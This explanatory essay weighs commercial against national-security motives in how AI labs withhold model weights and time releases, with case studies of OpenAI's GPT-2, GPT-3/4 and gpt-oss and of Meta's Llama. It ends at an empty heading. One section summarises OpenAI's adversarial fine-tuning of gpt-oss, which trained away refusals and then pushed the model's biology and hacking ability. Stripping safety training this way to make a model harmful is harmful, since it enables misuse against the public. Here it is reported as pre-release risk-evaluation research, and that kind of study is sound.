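# Commercial and National Security Motives in How AI Labs Restrict Model Weights and Time Releases

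## What labs can restrict, and how to tell one motive from another

A company that builds a large AI model has to decide when to release it, whether to let anyone download it and, if not, who may use it. The leading developers, usually called labs, often say they restrict or delay a model because it is dangerous or because national security requires it. Critics answer that the same restrictions let a lab charge for access, hide its methods from rivals and spend less on running the model. The argument goes back at least to 2019, when the American lab OpenAI at first withheld a language model named GPT-2. By mid-2026 the US government was also involved. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described the country as essentially operating a licensing regime for frontier models, the ones at or near the highest capability of their time.

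Such cases are hard to judge because commercial interests and security concerns often lead to the same decision. Telling the two motives apart requires knowing exactly what a lab withholds, what it gains by doing so, and what it loses by delaying a release a few weeks.

### The range of access

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model behaves by setting how much importance it gives each part of its input. Training, which is very expensive, sets these numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without repeating that training.

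An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can use the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model.

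There are several stages between a secret model and a published one. Most of the following table comes from a scale in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That scale has no separate stage for gated access, which became important only in 2026.

| Access | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The lab's own staff | Flamingo (Google) |
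| Gated access | Organisations or people whom the lab or a government has approved | Claude Mythos (Anthropic) |
| General release in an app | Any customer, inside the lab's product | Midjourney v7 |
| General release through an API | Any customer, from their own software, sometimes with tools for adapting the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
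| Weights, code and training data | As above, and outsiders can study how the developer made it | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Developers lose the most control when they make a model's weights downloadable. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that until then, a developer can still update its safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the system down. After the weights are released, none of these measures works, and users can copy the file, retrain it and pass it on without the developer knowing.

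Publishing a model's weights also gives up most of the revenue from selling access, because other firms can host the same file and undercut the developer's price. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and still charges customers who prefer to run them on its cloud. Those customers are paying for computing and convenience, which other firms can also sell.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. The developer also can't force anyone to install a repaired version. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

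A lab can withhold a model's weights now and publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. This gives a lab a reason to start closed if it is unsure how dangerous the model is, or if it is unsure what price to charge. An initial decision to withhold weights therefore does not by itself show which motive a lab has.

### What a closed model earns

Closed weights became the norm at the leading American labs for models they could sell. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to GPT-3, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept weights and training methods private. The same paper notes that customers in one marketplace switch between open and closed models as relative prices and capabilities change, which suggests that the two compete.

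The price gap is wide. Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance* compared prices per million tokens (the word fragments labs bill by) in June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30, and V4 Flash, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, cost $0.14 and $0.28. The models differ in quality, and that difference is what the closed labs sell. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at less than a year. If a lab published its best weights, any hosting company with spare machines could sell access to the same model.

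Business customers know that cheaper models are available. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of companies switching to them "existential" for the labs. This is one executive's opinion, but the risk he describes is to the income that closed weights protect.

A second commercial reason to withhold weights is that they reveal a model's size and design, and a rival can build directly on them. Withholding them gives only partial protection, because a rival can still train its own model on answers it gets through the API, a practice called distillation. A lab worried about distillation therefore also has a commercial reason to limit who may use the model at all.

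A shortage of compute, the computing capacity needed to train and serve models, can also restrict a release. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on serving in the last months of 2025, against revenue of $6 billion, and that free users took 40% to 50% of its serving compute over the year. A lab with too few chips may limit a new model to a handful of customers because it can't serve more. The shortage is a physical limit and isn't evidence of greed or caution. But the lab still chooses which customers get the scarce capacity and how to explain the wait to the public, and the commercial motive can affect both choices.

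Profit does not always favour closure. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer does if it cares only about money. Its mathematical model has an established developer, a company that builds a product on that developer's AI model, and a rival developer that arrives later. Openness, which in the paper ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights, makes the product cheaper to build at first, but it also leaves behind public tools and know-how that make it cheaper to switch to the rival later. However, the more the company uses the first AI model, the better it knows that model's quirks and the less it wants to switch.

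The developer's strategy depends on how strong this effect of experience is. Where it is weak, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer opens up fully to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can (Harvest). Where it is somewhat stronger, the developer has a chance of keeping the customer, so it restricts openness to keep switching awkward (Defend). Where it is very strong, the developer cuts its fee and opens up again, though not completely, because heavy use now will tie the customer in later (Dominate). Openness therefore falls and then rises as the effect strengthens, even though nobody's opinion of the danger changes. This theory has not been tested against real firms' decisions. Still, it shows that closing a model is not in itself a sign of caution, nor is opening one a sign of generosity.

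### Security, and safety of another kind

One national security reason to restrict weights is that a criminal or terrorist who has them can retrain the model, unobserved, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Both open and closed models are trained to refuse such requests, but this training can be undone by anyone with the weights. The greatest fears are of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. A separate concern is that rival states' armies and intelligence services can use a published model on the same terms as everyone else.

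Stealing a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Protecting weights from theft is the security measure that labs have the least reason to resist, since the weights are also their most valuable property.

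Security does not always require keeping weights closed, though. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government is more secure when it holds weights itself, because no supplier can then cut it off or impose conditions of use. A private copy would give a government the same protection without public release. The argument for publishing weights is stronger for a state with no frontier lab of its own, because published weights may be the only ones it can get.

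A lab's safety concerns extend beyond national security, because AI could cause catastrophic harm without an enemy state being involved. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which a person uses a working model to cause harm, from malfunctions, in which the model itself goes wrong. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

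The two concerns call for different restrictions. If a lab is worried about hackers, it makes sense to limit access to vetted customers, such as banks and software firms that will use the model to repair their systems. If the worry is that the model acts against its instructions, vetting customers helps much less, since the model may misbehave for an honest bank too. Even a model kept inside the lab could misbehave on the lab's own computers. A lab that gives misbehaviour as its reason should therefore be working on the model or limiting what it can do and reach, while a lab that cites foreign spies should be spending money on security against theft.

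### What a release date is worth

Delaying a release is also a restriction, and how much it costs a lab depends on how the lab recovers its spending. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who had worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, made the usual argument in June 2026, when federal restrictions were holding up new models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that labs recoup a significant part of a frontier model's enormous cost in the first few months of broad availability, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies a government approves, so gated access cuts into the same income. Ball had a personal interest in the issue because he was about to set up a policy team at OpenAI, one of the labs in question (Cognitive Revolution,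 *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

The best public figures give stronger evidence that a leading model has a short window to earn money than that it recoups its cost in that time. Sevilla and colleagues examined GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Over those four months, the company took in about $6 billion from all its products and kept roughly $2 billion after paying for computing. That covered about 40% of the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, which would make the window even shorter. The estimate is rough because OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, and Sevilla and colleagues admit that counting only four months of research is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest thinking of frontier models as infrastructure that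 loses its value very fast.

Lab executives have given a more optimistic account, in which a model earns back its training cost even while the lab reports a loss. Dubach relays it in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* with round numbers. A model costs $100 million to train in one year and brings in $200 million the next. In that second year the lab also spends $1 billion on a successor, so its accounts show a loss of $800 million. Sevilla and colleagues tested this claim on GPT-5 and found that it did not hold for that model. Either way, a model has to earn its income before something better or cheaper replaces it.

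*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost of matching a model falls by nearly a fifth during a four-week delay in its release.

Some evidence also weighs against Ball's argument. In August 2026 an analyst circulated a chart on which Fable, then Anthropic's most capable model, accounted for only 11% of the company's revenue; most customers were paying for cheaper models. The source is weak, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) is a write-up of social media posts. If the number is right, delaying a flagship model costs a lab less in direct sales than Ball implies. The delay might still cost the lab money indirectly, because the best model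 attracts investors as well as customers who end up buying a smaller one.

Suppose a lab has a model better than anything else on sale, that this lead is worth $200 million a week in revenue, and that rivals will catch up 20 weeks after the planned launch. If the lab launches on time, the lead earns 20 × $200 million, or $4 billion. If it launches four weeks late and the rivals' catch-up date is fixed, the lead lasts 16 weeks and earns $3.2 billion, so the delay costs $800 million.

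If the rivals wait four weeks too, the lead lasts 20 weeks again and the lab still collects its $4 billion, only later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that costs it about $31 million. Between these extremes the rule is simple:

loss ≈ weekly value of the lead × (own delay − rivals' delay)

The $800 million is revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller. At the gross margin of about 30% that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, it would be about $240 million. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* quotes SemiAnalysis analysts who put the margin on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at over 70%, which would make the lost profit more than $560 million. It would be lower for a lab whose chips are all busy serving older models at a good price.

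So delaying alone is commercially very different for a lab from delaying together with the whole industry. After reading Anthropic's share prospectus closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not carry out most of "pacing the frontier", a proposal for slowing the most advanced work, unless the whole industry did the same (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company protecting its revenue would take that position, but so would one that sincerely feared the technology and thought that stopping alone would only put a less careful rival in front.

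### Reading a motive from conduct

Commentators had noticed the same ambiguity in September 2026. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the labs might sincerely want to slow down, but observed that a slower frontier would also benefit them strategically. Albergotti (2026) emphasized the business motive in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*. But the fact that a slowdown benefits a lab is evidence of its motive only if a sincere lab would have acted differently.

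Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little such an act proves. Take an observer who is undecided at even odds between two explanations of a lab's conduct, security and commerce. Suppose that a lab moved by security would restrict its model with probability 0.9, and a lab moved by commerce with probability 0.6. The lab restricts the model. The probability of the security explanation is now

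(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The observer has moved from 50% to 60% confidence that the motive is security. A sceptic who began at 20% would have reached 27%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the act's probabilities under the two motives, here 1.5, so an act that is likely under one motive is weak evidence if it is almost as likely under the other. A rarer act that is much harder to explain by profit, with probability 0.5 under security and 0.05 under commerce, would take the undecided observer from 50% to 91%. A press release citing danger would hardly change anyone's estimate, since a lab with either motive would be likely to write one.

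The useful evidence is conduct that one motive predicts and the other does not, so an obvious thing to check is whether a restriction lost the lab money. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an example from Anthropic's prospectus: the company put off training a new base model for over a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights. That is a real sacrifice for a lab in a race, but it could also have a commercial motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies can compete on safety and succeed commercially, in which case a visible sacrifice now may earn trust, and sales, later.

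We therefore have to consider both what a decision cost the lab and whether a lab that cared only about profit would have made the same decision. Such a lab would quite possibly have accepted the month's delay, because a thief who took the weights would also have taken the product. It would have been less likely to turn away paying customers when it had spare compute and no close rival. This test also works when motives are mixed, as they normally are and as the law requires at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, explains that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Because such a company has both kinds of motive, the test is whether it would have made the same decision without one of them.

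How a restriction ends can reveal more about a lab's motive than how it begins. If danger was the reason, the lab should relax the restriction when the danger falls, for instance once software makers have repaired the flaws that the model can find. If it relaxes the restriction in the week that new chips arrive, the stated reason looks weaker. Relaxing it days after a rival ships something similar also weakens the stated reason, but this evidence is more ambiguous because many risk assessments count only marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what existing models already make possible. Once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk of a second one is lower, so a lab sincerely worried about danger might lift its restriction at the same time as a purely commercial one.

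Private documents released through court cases or leaks can be compared with a lab's public reasons. They are the strongest evidence when the writer did not expect outsiders to read them. A prospectus falls between private documents and ordinary public statements, because the company is legally answerable for it but is also trying to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Labs have reason to understate their caution to investors and their interest in money to the public.

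The final test is whether a lab's restrictions are consistent with its own rules. This is fairer than comparing it with other labs because, as Özcan and colleagues note, there is no common standard, and one company may freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities in advance and sets out what the lab will do when tests find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A restriction is harder to attribute to a lab's current sales plans if it follows from a rule written before the model existed, or if the lab applies it equally to the products it most wants to sell. Zhang cautions that it is still unclear whether labs would keep these commitments under pressure.

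## OpenAI: from withholding GPT-2 to releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI has both withheld and published language models, and a lawsuit has made public some of its leaders' messages to one another about openness. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It had no product to sell when it withheld GPT-2 in February 2019.

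### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a coherent page on a subject the user chose. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold this version's weights, the training data and the training code, and release only a much smaller model. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

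Many researchers were unconvinced. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a day later that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and accused OpenAI of withholding it to get press coverage. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was less critical, and his institute had also released its own model, Grover, in stages. But he told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

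OpenAI published the rest of GPT-2 over the next nine months.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI withholds the three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI judges that many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have told OpenAI that they replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI reports no strong evidence of misuse |

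Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2 under agreements that barred commercial use, and OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of abuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted potential abusers into people with few skills, competent programmers, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. On the forums they found people discussing GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing code for either. The people discussing misuse understood little of the technology, and Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of GPT-2 had prompted their interest. If so, OpenAI's warning had started some of the talk about misuse.

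Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums is a poor way to detect the third group, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The finding of little misuse was therefore much better evidence about amateurs than about states.

Other results gave more cause for concern. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one experiment judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the New York Times, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen texts) until it wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's output, but considered that rate too low to rely on. It released the largest version anyway, partly because readers rated its text only slightly more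 credible than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72).

Protecting sales explains little of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, since OpenAI never sold the model and eventually gave it away. Publicity is a better commercial explanation, because a lab looking for investors gains from being known for a model too dangerous to publish. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a capped profit. But OpenAI didn't need nine months of monitoring and negotiations with universities to get publicity. It had also written in its Charter, about ten months before the announcement, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

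How the restriction ended also fits the stated reason fairly well. OpenAI relaxed it as others reproduced the model and no evidence of misuse appeared. A group at Brown University published its own version partly to prove it could be done. Other developers had released larger models since August, so OpenAI could have finished sooner if it had considered only the danger of GPT-2 itself. It kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need such precedents when it handled more dangerous research. OpenAI was apparently practicing for later models at least as much as it was guarding against this one, though the practice cost it little because no revenue depended on it.

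### GPT-3 and GPT-4: selling access

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its next model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, through an API while keeping the weights private. The first reason OpenAI (2020) gave was that selling access would pay for its research. It added that the models were too expensive for most organisations to run themselves and that an API would let it respond to misuse.

GPT-3 was expensive to run, which is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights. Small firms without the computers to run the model could still have used the API if OpenAI had also let others download it. The remaining motives are revenue and misuse, and OpenAI did act to limit misuse. It restricted access at first, reviewed each customer's software before it went live and refused uses it thought too open-ended. It had received tens of thousands of requests for access by September (OpenAI,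 2020), so it was probably turning away or delaying some paying customers, although it may also have admitted people slowly because it was short of machines.

Control over access later proved useful for national security. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations. OpenAI could not have cut off the hackers if they had held the weights themselves. This case supports the argument for closed weights, but it happened years after OpenAI had chosen to keep its weights closed.

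OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft is harder to explain as a response to danger. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it planned to cover its computing costs by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", according to the announcement quoted in *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product*. The term refers to systems short of artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do most things people can. In September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, though OpenAI's API customers kept their access.

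A lab worried about misuse might well license its model to only a few companies it trusted, but it would have no safety reason to promise one of them exclusive access. Buyers pay for exclusivity, and it would have been worth very little if OpenAI had published the weights. Musk's lawyers, in filings quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, say Microsoft also limited its first investment to $1 billion partly in the hope of pushing OpenAI to commercialise, and later wanted to see $100 million in revenue before it committed another $10 billion. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, but the exclusive licence is on the public record.

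OpenAI stopped publishing basic facts about how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it would share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of openness.

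According to The Decoder, Musk's lawsuit claimed that OpenAI had kept GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, not safety reasons. The details OpenAI left out would have been little use to a criminal, because knowing the size of GPT-4 doesn't help anyone write a phishing email with it. They would have helped a well-funded lab build a similar model. But such a lab would be a competitor and, if careless, also a danger, so withholding the details could serve both commercial and safety purposes. OpenAI's admission that competition mattered is credible because it was awkward for an organisation with a charitable mission. Its safety explanation is weaker evidence, because OpenAI would have had reason to give it whether or not safety was a motive.

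### The emails and the trial

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded the rival lab xAI in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking a promise to develop AI openly for the public. OpenAI responded a few days later by publishing old emails.

The most important email exchange dates from 2 January 2016. Musk had forwarded his co-founders a message he had received, which argued that publishing AI research would not make AI safe and might make it more dangerous. Sutskever replied that the worry concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes enormously more capable in a very short time. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant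 that everyone should benefit from AI, and that the company need not share the science. Musk answered "Yup" (Fortune, 2024).

Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) ended the quotation with an ellipsis just before those words in the main text of its post, but readers who opened the email found them. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic.

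This is strong evidence, because Sutskever was writing privately when OpenAI was weeks old and had nothing to sell. It also reverses the critics' usual account, since safety was the argument for secrecy, while openness served the lab's own interest in winning researchers away from Google. Other early emails also support the safety argument, such as Altman's November 2015 proposal for bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. However, the emails do not show that safety was the main reason for closing GPT-3 or GPT-4. Sutskever was imagining a machine that could rapidly outgrow human control rather than a product for writing marketing copy, and by 2020 OpenAI had an investor to repay.

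An email unsealed before the trial shows that Altman saw a competitive advantage in releasing a model openly. On 1 October 2022 he told the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, which published its models, or anyone else did. He wrote that such a release helps to discourage others from publishing similar models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

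His colleagues discussed the same rival in texts from that year, which Heath published. Sutskever worried that OpenAI wasn't doing enough with open source to "really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, saw a chance to set standards for a growing group of developers and to "maximize our chance of maintaining lead, reducing competition". But she objected to rushing out a release in a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar model. By then GPT-3 was more than two years old, and OpenAI had already shown GPT-4 to its board. Altman was proposing to give away an ability that OpenAI was about to surpass, to deprive newcomers of a market. OpenAI did not release such a model at the time, but the email shows a clearly commercial motive for opening weights.

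The trial in spring 2026 settled less than these documents did. In his opening, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the Microsoft deals had ended OpenAI's openness (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). In closing, he argued that its leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt replied that no record existed of a promise to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In cross-examination he confronted Musk with the "Yup", as Robertson reported from the courtroom. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*), so it did not have to decide why OpenAI had closed its models.

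### The return to open weights

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept publishing weights for models outside its main business, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It did not publish another language model's weights until 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes, roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek had changed the debate over open weights that January by publishing R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models. On 31 January Altman wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority. In June he postponed the promised model because the researchers had achieved something unexpected.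 In July he postponed it again for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. At the launch he said he hoped the world would build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values.

That last aim is a national security argument for publishing weights, and it coincides with OpenAI's commercial interest, because developers who build on an American open model instead of a Chinese one may later buy OpenAI's paid models. OpenAI had already taken a milder form of this position before DeepSeek released R1. Its 2024 submission argued that the best American AI industry would include both open weights and paid access. But OpenAI acted on this position only after DeepSeek had shown that good open models would spread without OpenAI's help.

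### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Developers of open models had usually tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, but an attacker can train those refusals away. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore tried to do what a capable attacker would. Before the release, they fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking.

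OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with no loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while answering specialist questions, including some on laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

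Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model. Under its safety framework, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons or comparably increases other severe risks. In biology, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, but of the three Chinese models, only DeepSeek's was available in time.

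| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
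| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Zhang gives a slightly different figure for the first test, putting gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3, but the two were nearly level on either figure. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It managed its time badly, gave up on promising approaches and misused its tools, all general weaknesses that more hacking practice didn't fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

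According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous, after fine-tuning, with Chinese models they had not fine-tuned. This probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added, which strengthens the case for release. But the case is weakened by the small training sets, the simple tools, and the use of harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack in most tests. Nobody measured whether a novice with gpt-oss could do more in a real laboratory. The result also applies to the attack methods of mid-2025, but the weights will still be available when people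 have better methods.

Wallace and colleagues point out another problem with judging a release by its marginal risk. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can become high without anyone having taken a large step. They therefore recommend also considering absolute danger, as OpenAI does with its High threshold.

### Did gpt-oss cost OpenAI anything?

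The study also contains the best evidence that OpenAI was giving away roughly the ability of a model it charged for. On general tests of science and mathematics, gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI was selling through its API.

The loss was probably still small, though nobody outside OpenAI can put a figure on it. OpenAI kept o3 closed and launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, so customers had a reason to keep paying. Those who mainly wanted a cheap model could already use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. The biology comparisons suggest, but don't prove, that those models were about as good in general use. If they were, most of the sales that free weights could take from o4-mini were already at risk.

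The safety rule and the commercial interest also set much the same limit on what OpenAI could give away. In July 2025, it had treated ChatGPT Agent, a paid product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and sold it with safeguards. Such safeguards no longer hold once a model's weights are published, so OpenAI could safely publish only a weaker model. A company protecting its revenue would also have published a weaker model, as Altman had proposed in 2022 for competitive reasons.

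That email shows that a profit-seeking OpenAI might well have released something like gpt-oss. Releasing a model's weights is therefore poor evidence of generosity or of concern for American security. The email can't prove what OpenAI intended three years later, because by then Sutskever and Murati had both left and it was too late to discourage rivals from publishing strong models.

The testing is better evidence that OpenAI was concerned about danger. A lab interested only in sales or goodwill could have measured refusals, as other developers did, without risking an embarrassing result about its own model. OpenAI had argued in its 2024 submission, more than a year before gpt-oss, that developers should test open models for malicious fine-tuning, so it did not invent the standard to justify this release. The July delay is weaker evidence, because postponing a free model loses no sales. If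 the fine-tuned model had reached High, OpenAI's caution would have faced a harder test, because the company would have had to choose between following its threshold and releasing a model it had already promised.

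## Meta: open Llama, closed Muse Spark, open Muse Glimmer

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so unlike OpenAI, it could publish a language model without giving away something it sold. It launched its Llama models in February 2023 and kept publishing their weights for more than two years. In April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Six months later it published the weights of a newer version.

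### Why Meta gave Llama away

Two products are complements if having one makes the other more useful, as with cars and petrol. People drive more when petrol gets cheaper, so a carmaker would benefit if petrol were sold at cost. AI models are a complement to Meta's apps because they improve the feeds, advertising tools and assistants that keep people on the apps. Meta therefore gains when good models are cheap, while a lab that makes its money selling access to models loses.

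Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made much of this argument in an open letter in July 2024. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed lab's. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) reproduces his claim that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for roughly half the cost of closed models like GPT-4o, and his complaint that Apple taxed developers and restricted what Meta could build on its phones. Meta might end up in the same position again if a rival's closed model became the standard, and a free model that thousands of other firms used and improved would protect it from that.

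These are commercial reasons, and they would hold even if Zuckerberg had no opinion about the dangers of AI. The licence also fits these reasons. From Llama 2 onwards, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission from Meta, which could refuse. This clause affected almost no one except a handful of very large technology companies. It did nothing for security, because terrorists and foreign armies fall below that threshold.

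According to The Japan Times (2025), Zuckerberg also argued on national security grounds that the United States would stay ahead of China in AI if new products were built on an American model. DeepSeek gave developers a free Chinese alternative when it published R1 in January 2025. If national security was Meta's main reason for openness, the company now had more reason to publish. The commercial case was weaker in one respect, because Chinese labs were making models cheap at their own expense, but Meta still wanted developers to build on its technology. Over the following year, Meta moved towards closed models.

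### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

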